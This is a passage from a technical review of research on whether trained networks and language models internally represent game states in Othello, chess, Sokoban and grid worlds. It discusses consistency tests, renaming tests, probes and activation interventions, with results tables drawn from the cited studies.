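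One weakness of the scores is their probability threshold, which makes a model look worse than it is. A network trained on good play learns to give bad moves a low probability, so the score treats some legal moves as if the network had classified them as illegal. The detour results don't have this problem because they count only the moves the network chooses.

Compression precision is scored all or nothing for each pair of histories. The researchers sampled 30 continuations per pair, and one disagreement was enough to fail the pair. If every continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of disagreement, half the pairs would fail. The random-walk network, which scored 50%, may therefore treat about 98% of continuations consistently.

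The same caution applies to the language models in the study, which solved puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings open, its judgements of five sampled follow-up statements all matched across the two sets only 21% of the time. Independent errors in about 16% of judgements would be enough to produce that score. The other models scored between 8% and 53% in the paper's table, although its text gives a maximum of 40%. These results, for models from 2024 and earlier, are clearer evidence of unreliable judgement than of the absence of any model of the seats.

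### Forcing an illegal move

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal history. This criterion needs no threshold, because one illegal move proves the network unsound. To find such a move, they have an adversary play White against a chess network. The adversary picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

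None of their 24 networks was sound. One of the better ones was trained to predict the next move on 10 million random games. It eventually made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the network's own preferred legal moves, 67% when White moved at random, and 97% against the adversary. The network had evidently learned much of what makes a move legal, but an opponent could steer it towards errors, so they were not just random slips.

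### What a network finds easy to learn next

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) look for a world model in how a trained network generalises when it learns something new, rather than in the moves it makes. Their inductive-bias probe is a training procedure, not a classifier that reads activations. They randomly label each state 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled histories, and see which labels it gives to other histories. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

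On the lake, suppose the network learns that the label after "Right, Down" is 1. If it thinks in terms of cells, it should give "Down, Right" the same label without having seen it. Writing m_D(x) for the label that the network gives to history x after training on dataset D, and φ(x) for the true state, the two scores are

R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

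One metric measures how often the network gives the same label to histories that lead to the same state, and another measures how often it gives different labels to histories that lead to different states. The paper rescales both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

The Othello test compared networks trained on 20 million games with untrained networks of the same design. All the test histories contained the same moves in different orders, so a network couldn't succeed by checking which squares had been played.

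| Architecture | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on games | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Training on games made four of the five networks more likely to treat identical boards alike, but it also made all five more likely to treat different boards alike. The networks seem to have grouped boards by which moves are legal. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to write out the board, the incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Training to predict the next move rewards a network for identifying legal moves, and different boards can have the same ones.

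The random labels may make the test too harsh. A network that stored the board square by square would tend to give similar labels to boards that differ by a few discs, which would lower its D-IB even though it had every square correct. But networks with better scores also did better when they learned natural functions of the board, such as which colour has more discs, so the scores measure something useful whether or not a low one rules out a stored board.

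In the same group's best-known example, a transformer predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, and its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

### Grading a board by the moves it allows

A grader could accept a wrong board if the network still gets the legal moves right. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tracking World States with Language Models* that the consequences of an error matter more than the number of wrong squares. For example, a chess position with a missing king can be more than 98% correct by cell accuracy but make no sense in chess.

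One method compares a predicted board with the true one by testing whether move sequences that are legal from one are also legal from the other. A program starts from the predicted board and plays m random legal moves in a row. Precision, p_m, is the probability that the whole sequence is also legal from the true board. Recall, r_m, is the probability that a sequence generated the same way from the true board is also legal from the predicted one.

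Longer sequences reveal more differences but are harder to score accurately. If 90% of moves are shared at every step, 66% of four-move sequences are shared, but only 12% of twenty-move ones. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the sequence length m. Harang and colleagues therefore estimate the fraction shared at each step separately and multiply the results, so the number needed grows only with the square of m.

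In one test, GPT-4o received the opening moves of 10,000 human games from Lichess, cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and had to write out the position. With m = 4, average precision fell from about 0.6 after the shortest openings to 0.015 after the longest. Random boards scored about 0.0008 after five moves, so GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was clearly tracking some of the position after the shortest openings, but it had lost most of that by the longest. An average of 0.6 could come from a mixture of perfect and useless boards, or from boards that were all somewhat wrong.

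Across all the games, precision agreed fairly well with edit distance, the number of characters that would have to change to correct the written position (rank correlation 0.69). This correlation almost disappeared among the longest games, so the choice of measure matters a great deal for badly wrong boards.

The worked board shows what this method misses. After the first push, the player is at (3,2) and the box is at (4,2). In this example, a move is legal if it changes the board, and the three wrong answers from the earlier comparison of grading methods are graded with m = 1.

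| Board | Legal moves | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True board | Up, Left | | |
| Old board repeated | Up, Left, Down | 67% | 100% |
| Box lost | Up, Left, Down | 67% | 100% |
| Target misplaced | Up, Left | 100% | 100% |

Losing the box carries no greater penalty than repeating the old board. Misplacing the target isn't penalized at all, because targets don't affect which moves are possible, even though a player with the wrong target will push the box to the wrong place. A misplaced target could show up only in sequences of four moves or more, and only if the game ends when the box reaches its target.

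Scoring by legal moves can also be too severe in chess. If a model places every piece correctly but writes that it is White's turn instead of Black's, its position shares no legal moves with the true one, and precision is zero. Legal-move scores are a useful supplement to exact match, but a tester who used them alone would give high scores to the kind of partial board that Vafa and colleagues found in their Othello networks.

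### Renaming the symbols

The next tests change the words used in a game's rules but keep the game the same. In the general game playing study, Świechowski and colleagues made three reworded versions of the rules of all 35 games, using numbered placeholders such as "term1", ordinary words such as "chair", or random strings. The models then had to work out the opening position and apply five moves. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct states.

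| Names used in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Numbered placeholders | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The paper calls the overall loss mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings but not for GPT-OSS 120B, which lost about four fifths of its correct answers. Unrelated words reduced exact answers the most in all four models, probably because the words' usual meanings interfered with their roles in the game. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loss from numbered placeholders doubled from 9 points after one move to 18 after ten, so the original names also helped it keep track of a long calculation.

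Familiar names may sometimes hurt as well. In ordinary checkers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 65% to 90% when placeholders replaced the familiar names. This may be chance, since there were apparently only about 20 questions per game. But familiar meanings could plausibly mislead a model, because in farmers, a trading game, the models applied a common-sense rule that was not in the written description.

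*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a similar test that included Sokoban. Each model received the rules and a new puzzle in a formal planning language and had to return a complete solution, which a program checked. In the second version, random strings replaced every name. The table shows how many of 45 Sokoban puzzles each model solved.

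| Model | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 15 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 14 |

The best conventional planning program solved 22, and renaming does not affect such programs. DeepSeek-R1's success depended entirely on the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well without them, though it often used many more reasoning tokens.

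However, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it consistently recognised the renamed puzzles as Sokoban from their structure, so it could have used what it had already learned about the game. To recognise them, it had to work out from the rules that they described pushing boxes on a grid, which it couldn't have done by matching words. Corrêa and colleagues found that the model never recognised four other kinds of problem. It solved 141 of these problems with the original names and 134 without them, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

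Models may also recognize simpler games in disguise. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) covers a form of tic-tac-toe in which players claim numbers from 1 to 9 and need three that add up to 15. The paper reports that models played about as well as in the ordinary game and often worked out that it was tic-tac-toe.

### When fine-tuning teaches the words instead of the game

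Renaming can also show what a model has memorised. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,981 Sokoban positions, each paired with the right move. They then changed the commands in the prompt so that 1 meant up, 2 meant down and so on. The model's success rate fell from 98% to zero.

Despite this result, the model could still play Sokoban. Lin and colleagues tested this by keeping the prompt that asked for numbers but having the game accept only the original words, and the model solved 93% of those puzzles. It was ignoring the instruction because the instruction had never changed during training.

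The remedy was to use four randomly chosen words as the commands in each training example. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for this change, for training on written reasoning, and for reinforcement learning after a short period of fine-tuning.

| Training | Original commands | Numbers | Arbitrary symbols | Asked for numbers, only words accepted | 10 by 10 board, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
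| Moves only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 19 |
| Moves only, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 84 | 0 | 9 |
| Written reasoning | 100 | 80 | 22 | 3 | 28 |
| Written reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 98 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 55 | 0 | 10 |

Varying the commands fixed the failure on new commands, but the model did even worse than before on larger boards with more boxes. Passing a renaming test therefore shows that a model uses its instructions, but is little evidence of how much of the game it models. Failing one can be just as misleading without a control like the earlier one, which accepted the old words.

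### Changing the rules

A tester can directly distinguish remembered answers from calculated ones by introducing a new rule. Suppose that walking into a box on the worked board makes the player and the box swap places. After the move Down from the start, the player is at (3,2) and the box is at (2,2). A model that answers (4,2) for the box has applied the ordinary push rule. The tester should also explain the ordinary rule in equally unfamiliar wording, to check that the model can follow instructions worded that way.

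*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) applies this logic outside board games. In the study, ChatGPT tracked boxes and keys under counterintuitive rules, such as one that reversed true and false. Ignoring the new rule would score 0%, and guessing would score 50%. ChatGPT scored 70–80%, so it was using the new rule, but it did much better under normal rules, so the old meanings still interfered. Invented words helped more often than they hurt, much as random strings lowered performance less than unrelated words did in the game descriptions.

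*Baba Is AI* (2024) tests models on a game in which the player can change the rules. The rules are sentences made of blocks, so a player can push a block out of line to cancel "wall is stop" or line blocks up to form "door is win". GPT-4o and two Gemini 1.5 models failed badly when they had to break one rule and make another.

Much newer models do far better with unfamiliar rules, at least when they are told the rules. *Witness* (2026) tests models on puzzle games whose rules they normally have to discover. For eight of the games, it compares the effect of a card stating the rules and winning condition with that of general advice of the same length. With the card, Claude Opus 5 solved every level in the test, and its score for efficiency relative to human play rose by 34.1 points to 97.8. This suggests that Opus 5's main difficulty was finding the rules rather than using them. A second model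 still struggled even with the card.

Agents can now find unfamiliar rules as well. In *Memento 3* (2026), a language model writes down its current theory of a game, turns it into a program and revises the theory whenever the program makes a wrong prediction. The agent cleared all 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives no instructions, using 44% as many actions as people needed. This is strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat familiar games. It doesn't establish what the network itself represents, because the state and the rules are in a readable program outside the network.

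### Partial world models

Defenders of world models can reasonably reply to the consistency tests that few networks do anything perfectly. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model requires the state to be recoverable from a network's activations, but they accept an approximate match. They treat it as evidence that a world model explains part of the network's behaviour and rules of thumb explain the rest. On this view, a chess network that an adversary can force into an illegal move may still track most of the board most of the time.

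People are inconsistent too, though there is too little evidence of this to support the argument. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people learned ten unfamiliar video games by playing them, and the median participant solved nine. In one game that required quick planning to protect allies, the median participant didn't complete a single level. But these were new games, not altered versions of familiar ones, and people can fail under time pressure even when they understand the rules.

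The reply can also become too easy to make, since almost any mixture of right and wrong answers fits a "partial" world model. It is more useful if it predicts which answers will be wrong. A model that has learned the false rule that boxes can pass through walls should make the same mistake however the player reached the wall and whatever the box is called. It would pass the compression test and fail exact match on blocked pushes. If the mistake depends on the order of earlier moves or the name of the box, lookup is the better explanation for that part of the game.

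## Looking for the board inside the network

Researchers can also look for the board in a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute to predict the next token. A probe tests whether a simple classifier can identify the board from those numbers. An intervention changes the numbers to represent a different board and tests whether the network's answer changes to match.

### How a probe works

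Suppose a network receives the worked board's opening position and the moves "Down, Left". A researcher would take four steps to find out whether the network's activations contain the box's new position.

1. Run the network on many boards and lists of moves, and save the activation vector x that one layer computes at the end of each list.
2. Have the game program replay the moves, and label each vector with the true contents of a cell, such as (4,2).
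3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the vector, leaving the network itself unchanged.
4. Test the classifier on games that it did not see in training.

The simplest probe is linear:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Each row of W holds the weights for one possible content of the cell, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds a layer, p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This probe can find more complicated patterns, but it can also do more of the calculation itself.

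A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. One baseline is to always guess the most common contents of the cell. Another is to train a probe on the same network with random weights, since even a random network preserves some information about its input.

If the probe correctly predicts a box at (4,2) after "Down, Left", and does equally well on other boards, the activations contain the box's position. But the researcher chose the labels and trained the probe, so the network's later layers may never use that information.

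### How an intervention works

After "Down, Left", the player is at (3,1) and the box is at (4,2). Without changing the prompt, the researcher edits the activations until the probe decodes the box's position as (3,2), then asks the network where the player will be after Right. The player would move to (3,2) with the box in its true position, but if the box were at (3,2), the wall at (3,3) would block the push and the player would stay at (3,1). If the network uses its representation of the box to predict the move, its answer should change from (3,2) to (3,1).

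With a nonlinear probe, the researcher makes the edit in small steps, each of which reduces the probe's loss L on the desired board B′:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

With a linear probe, changing the activations x takes only one addition, x′ = x + αw, because the probe's weights w for the desired contents are a direction in activation space. In both cases α sets the size of the change.

The edit must produce the answer that fits the edited board. If any change counted as success, merely damaging the network could pass as evidence of a representation. A failed edit is hard to interpret, because later layers can restore the original board from earlier tokens.

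### Othello, 2022 to 2025

The best-known experiments use Othello. A legal move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied but not the current colour of each disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the names of the squares. The move it rated most likely to come next was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it.

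Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got 20.4% of squares wrong even at the best layer, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got 1.7% wrong, compared with 25.4% on an untrained network, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

The difficulty came from what the earlier probes were trained to identify. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The table shows each method's accuracy on Othello-GPT at its best layer.

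| Method | Squares correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Guess the most common contents at that point in the game | 61.8 |
| Linear probe: black, white or empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear probe: black, white or empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe: mine, yours or empty | 99.6 |

Arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be 1 for the mover's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t is 1. A linear probe can only add weighted numbers, so it can't get this product from m and t. It can still find the empty squares, which make up about 53% of squares. If it guessed the colour of the rest, it would score about 76%, close to what the linear probes for colour achieved.

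A low probe score may therefore mean that the researcher probed for the wrong variable. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), linear probes for the digit in each Sudoku cell beat guessing but never became fully accurate. Other probes predicted which digits were still possible in a cell, and their weights suggested that the network combines information about rows, columns and boxes instead of representing each of the 81 cells separately.

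If errors were independent, a probe that reads 99.6% of squares correctly would get the whole Othello board right about 77% of the time.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues changed one disc in the network's representation of the board, then compared the network's N most probable moves with the N legal moves on the edited board. They counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. They had to repeat the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers partly undid it.

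They also tried boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained those boards, so the network can't have memorised which moves go with them. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by adding a single vector at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors after changing a disc's colour and 0.02 after erasing a disc.

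Nanda and colleagues also found a direction that marks the discs flipped by the latest move. Subtracting this direction for one flipped disc reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board on which that disc had not flipped. Of the results in these experiments, this comes closest to a representation of what a move does rather than where the discs are.

These results came from one small network trained only on Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the study with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, trained to predict Othello moves. They report accuracy of up to 99% in "unsupervised grounding", which connects a model's internal features with the game without labelled examples. The models had also learned very similar features of the board. Othello-GPT's board representation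 is therefore unlikely to be specific to its architecture, though similar features in two models don't show that either model uses them.

### Chess and checkers

Othello-GPT learned its board well only when trained on random games. A version trained on about 110,000 championship games made illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of its squares wrong. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that there had been too few human games, and trained two networks on 16 million human chess games, read one character at a time.

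Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller one. Much of this accuracy does not depend on training, since probes on untrained networks scored about 75%. That baseline is high because many chess squares are empty or still hold their opening piece.

For the intervention, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and erased it from the activations, but not from the text. Without the edit, the networks still moved that piece so often that only about 41% of their moves were legal on a board without it. With the edit, the figure rose to 92.0% for the larger network and 90.4% for the smaller.

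The edited networks also made the expected mistakes. The larger network's share of moves that were legal on the real board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, because it now moved other pieces onto the square it represented as empty. In one example, the edit also had the unintended effect of making the network's representation of the other pawns less distinct.

The chess networks represented the players' skill as well as the board. A linear probe distinguished strong players from weak ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the direction for strong play to the larger network's activations raised its win rate against a weak chess program from 16.7% to 43.2%. The networks were trained only to predict the next move in a transcript, and a player's skill helps predict that move even though it is not part of the state of the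 game.

In checkers, a network scored well on probes but played poorly. *CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) trained one network on human games and another on random games. The second network generated very few valid games, yet probes could read the board from it about as accurately as from the first. The low number of valid games is partly due to strict scoring, since one wrong character made a whole game invalid. But the result is also consistent with a network that represents the board and fails to use it. The paper names its lack of interventions as a limitation.

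The same problem appears in research on large language models. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) finds a gap between what probes can read about technical drawings from a model's activations and what the model answers in matching multiple-choice questions. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) argues that worked examples in the prompt can get a model to use a representation it has already formed.

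### Tracking a position on a grid

Othello always starts from the same board, whereas every Sokoban puzzle has its own layout. Layouts also vary in BabyAI, a grid world in which a sentence such as "go to the grey key" sets the task. *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (Yun, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trained a "blindfolded" transformer that received the starting layout, the instruction and the moves so far, but not the boards in between. In half of the training examples it also received the final board, because the task was otherwise too hard.

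They used nonlinear probes to look for the current board. The table's first row gives accuracy in per cent. The other rows give mean average precision, a score out of 100 that weights rare and common objects equally.

| What the probe predicts | Copy of the starting board | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's position | 7.4 | 10.2 | 99.5 |
| Types of object next to the player | 39.8 | 47.8 | 75.2 |
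| Colours next to the player | 23.2 | 31.8 | 75.1 |
| Types of object on the whole board | 82.2 | 24.4 | 64.4 |
| Colours on the whole board | 80.1 | 19.7 | 67.4 |

The network computed the player's position from the moves almost perfectly. But copying the starting layout predicted the whole board more accurately than the probe did. The network may still have had the layout, because the starting board remained in the input, where later layers could use it, while the probe read only the activations for the latest move.

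The results are good evidence that the network tracks what changes, but Yun and colleagues did not edit its representation of the position to see whether its moves would change to match.

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) used interventions on GPT-2 networks trained on walks through a grid. A network trained on random walks depended on the earlier direction words only in its first layers, and by the middle layers it had combined them into coordinates. A network trained on shortest paths kept relying on the route, even after further training on random walks. This fits the consistency tests on street directions, in which networks trained on random walks also did best.

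### When the probe does the calculation

A sceptic can explain many of these results without assuming that the network represents the board. The activations might contain only a record of the moves, and the probe might learn the rules from its labels and compute the board from that record. This explanation is more plausible when the probe is more powerful.

An untrained network is a partial control. Its activations still contain a jumbled record of the moves, and probes do much worse on them than on a trained network's activations, but training may only make that record easier to read. A second method, the control task, gives each word a random label. A probe that can learn random labels can memorise, so its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the network represents them. But random labels follow no rules, so the control task can't detect whether a probe has learned the rules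 of a game.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control for this case. They trained a language model with 350 million parameters on half a million short programs that steer a robot around an 8 by 8 grid. Each program followed five pairs of grids showing the robot's world before and after the program ran, but the training data included no grids from the middle of a run. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

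The researchers then trained probes to predict, after each command the model wrote, the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. For the control, they kept the same activations but changed what the commands meant. In one version, left and right turns swapped meanings. In the other, "turn right" meant "move", "move" meant "turn left", and the remaining commands changed as well. They calculated the robot's new path under each version and trained new probes to predict it.

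Suppose that Down and Left swap meanings on the worked board. After the words "Down, Left", the player goes left and then down, which leads to (3,1) as before but never touches the box, so the new label for the box is (3,2) instead of (4,2). If the activations hold only the words, a probe should learn the new labels as easily as the old ones, but if they hold the box's real position, the new labels should be harder to learn.

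The table shows the average accuracy of the probes, in per cent.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Small nonlinear | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Larger nonlinear | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the changed meanings, so the activations must contain more than a record of the commands. But the larger nonlinear probe still scored 76.1% for a language that the model had never seen, compared with 82.3% for the real one. The 82.3% clearly doesn't measure how much of the state the model had worked out. The 6.2-point gap isn't an exact measure either, because a probe might find the robot's real position and convert it to its position under the changed meanings.

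Jin and Rinard also report signs that the model represents states its program has not yet reached, but this evidence is weaker. For the state two commands ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, while repeating the current state scored 75.6%. For the state one command ahead, repeating the current state did better than the probe.

A successful edit is harder to dismiss on these grounds. If the board existed only in the probe, pushing the activations in the probe's direction should not make the network play moves that are legal on that board. The objection is therefore weaker against the Othello and chess results than against the grid results.

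### Hidden cards

In Othello and chess, the list of moves determines the state, but a poker player has to form beliefs about hidden cards. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a network based on GPT-2 on more than two million computer-generated hands of Texas Hold'em and probed it for two quantities.

The first was the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pairs. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. However, the rank depends only on cards in the text, and the probes were most accurate in the earliest layers, so the nonlinear probe may have computed much of the answer itself.

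The other quantity, equity, measures the hand's chance of winning against cards that the player can't see. The nonlinear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulated games, accounting for about a third of the variation. This is modest evidence of a belief about the hidden cards, because equity is a single number, while a full belief gives a probability for every combination of those cards, and a network could estimate equity fairly well just by recognising strong hands. Kamel and colleagues also note that their simulated players were simpler than real ones and that hands such as flushes came up too seldom to test.

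*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests whether language models represent a full belief, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state. Ordinary language models read long sequences of symbols from a process whose hidden state changes at random, and linear probes recover the correct probabilities from the models' activations. Because a belief also determines how likely each next symbol is, the paper checks whether the activations contain more than those likelihoods. A similar test on FrozenLake would try to recover the probability that the player is in each cell after a few slippery moves.

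### One rule for the board or many local ones

Another objection is that Othello-GPT represents the board but hasn't learned the rule for updating it. Researchers who studied the network's individual neurons in 2024 found many narrow rules. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the represented owner of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. This shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

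Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three layers recognised about three quarters of the 1,036 possible patterns almost perfectly. The researchers thought the network probably relies on many such rules, though they could not exclude the possibility that it also uses a more compact method.

The worked board has twelve pushes that succeed. A network of this kind could learn a separate rule for each, predict the board perfectly, and still have no rule for a push on a board with different walls.

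A defender can reply that a transformer could hardly work any other way. It has a fixed number of layers and processes all the moves in parallel, so it can't update a board one move at a time. As Nanda and colleagues point out, that would take as many layers as a game has moves. The network may also use the local rules to build its board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which looks for such rules, still describes a two-stage process in which the network updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves.

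From about the middle of the game, however, Othello-GPT often computes the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses shortcuts when few squares are empty. It still uses its representation of the board, since edits to that representation worked even late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors.

The objection therefore weakens the claim that the network learns the rules, but not the claim that it represents the state. A network can represent the board accurately without having a general rule for how moves change it. Its errors should then be concentrated in patterns that were rare in training, which would fit the chess networks that an adversary could steer into illegal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) studies the rules directly by looking in Othello-GPT's activations for signs that a move has broken them.

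Large language models also seem to assemble their maps from pieces. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) studied how models answer questions about relationships that a text implies but doesn't state. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could do this, even with invented names. They mostly stored links between pairs of things and combined them when a question required it, rather than placing everything in one coordinate system. Altering the stored links changed the models' behavior in predictable ways, as if they had read a different text. For a Sokoban board, such a model might store "the box is below the player" and "the target is to the right of the box" without storing a grid.

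### The full state or only what the goal needs

An agent can play well without keeping the whole state. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, distinguish three ways of simplifying a state, according to what each one preserves:

- The most detailed keeps everything needed to predict rewards and future states.
- A coarser one keeps only the value of each action, Q*(s, a), which is the best total reward that can follow from taking action a in state s.
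- The coarsest keeps only the best action.

After the first push on the worked board, the most detailed version includes the positions of the player, box, target and walls. The version based on values includes only the fewest total moves in which the puzzle can end after each choice: three for Left, four for Down or Right, and five for Up. Down and Right are blocked, so choosing either wastes a move. The coarsest version is only "Left". An agent with only "Left" in its activations would make the correct move without representing where the box is.

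The researchers built a task in which these versions differ. A model reads which objects are in a row of containers and must move them one at a time into a new arrangement. Without further training, Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters, solved 2% of the tasks and Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters solved 3%. After supervised fine-tuning, they solved 92% and 88%.

Probes then tested whether each fact about the state could be recovered from the models. In models that had learned the task well, the facts that mattered for the next steps were easier to recover than either the full arrangement or the facts needed to predict that arrangement. Phi-3, a stronger model, showed a similar pattern without fine-tuning. Models that performed near chance preserved none of these three kinds of information well.

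This suggests that training an agent to win may teach it to leave out parts of the board. It doesn't prove that the model has lost that information, because the probes read the activations from which the model predicts its next action, and the starting arrangement is still in the prompt, where the model can return to it later.

Li, Cao and Cheung use the same distinction to reinterpret Othello-GPT. In Othello, the set of legal moves reveals most of the board, so probing a network that kept only what it needed to predict legal moves would give almost the same results as probing one that modelled the whole game. An experiment in BabyAI gives this reading some support. Colours mattered there only because the instructions mentioned them, and when Yun and colleagues trained the blindfolded network without instructions, the score for colours on the whole board fell from 67.4 to 21.4, about the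 level of an untrained network.

Sokoban would separate the two possibilities better than Othello does, because legal moves in Sokoban don't depend on the target. Representing the target would help a network trained on solutions, but not one trained to continue random legal games.

### Sokoban and FrozenLake

No one appears to have published probes of a text-trained language model on Sokoban or FrozenLake. The closest study to FrozenLake is Arghal, Chen and colleagues' *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a printed grid with walls and a goal, formatted so that every cell was exactly one token. Nonlinear probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the player and the goal.

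Before the model reasoned, its activations contained more about the layout and about moves further ahead. Afterwards they mainly contained the next move, much as one would expect of an agent that keeps what its goal requires. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the map in its activations, but that is weaker evidence that it used the map than a successful edit of the map would be. The prompt also contained the whole grid, so finding the player's position in the activations doesn't show that the model had worked it out.

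*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses linear probes on a fine-tuned language model that has been given part of a plan and one further action. One probe predicts whether the action is allowed, and others predict whether each fact about the state will be true afterwards. These probes would suit Sokoban, where they could test separately for blocked pushes and for the box's new position on the worked board.

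Much more is known about Sokoban agents that never read text. They learn by trial and error from the board, and researchers have found plans in their activations. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained linear probes to predict which way the player and the boxes would move, and which box the player would push next. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decoded plans square by square, and compared its probes with others that were given only the board. On the worked board, such a plan would mark (3,2) as a square where the player will push the box down, and (4,2) as one where the player will push it right. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism one such network uses to plan.

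These agents have an advantage over language models because their internal memory has the same layout as the board. A probe for one square can therefore read the activations at that square. A language model receives the board as a row of tokens and has to learn which tokens represent neighbouring squares.

A plan also differs from a world model. It records the pushes the agent intends to make, and may not include what would happen after a push the agent would never choose. A network can still depend on such a plan. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that learned without text, represents the best moves for later turns and relies on them to choose its move in some positions.

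## Training agents to describe and predict the board

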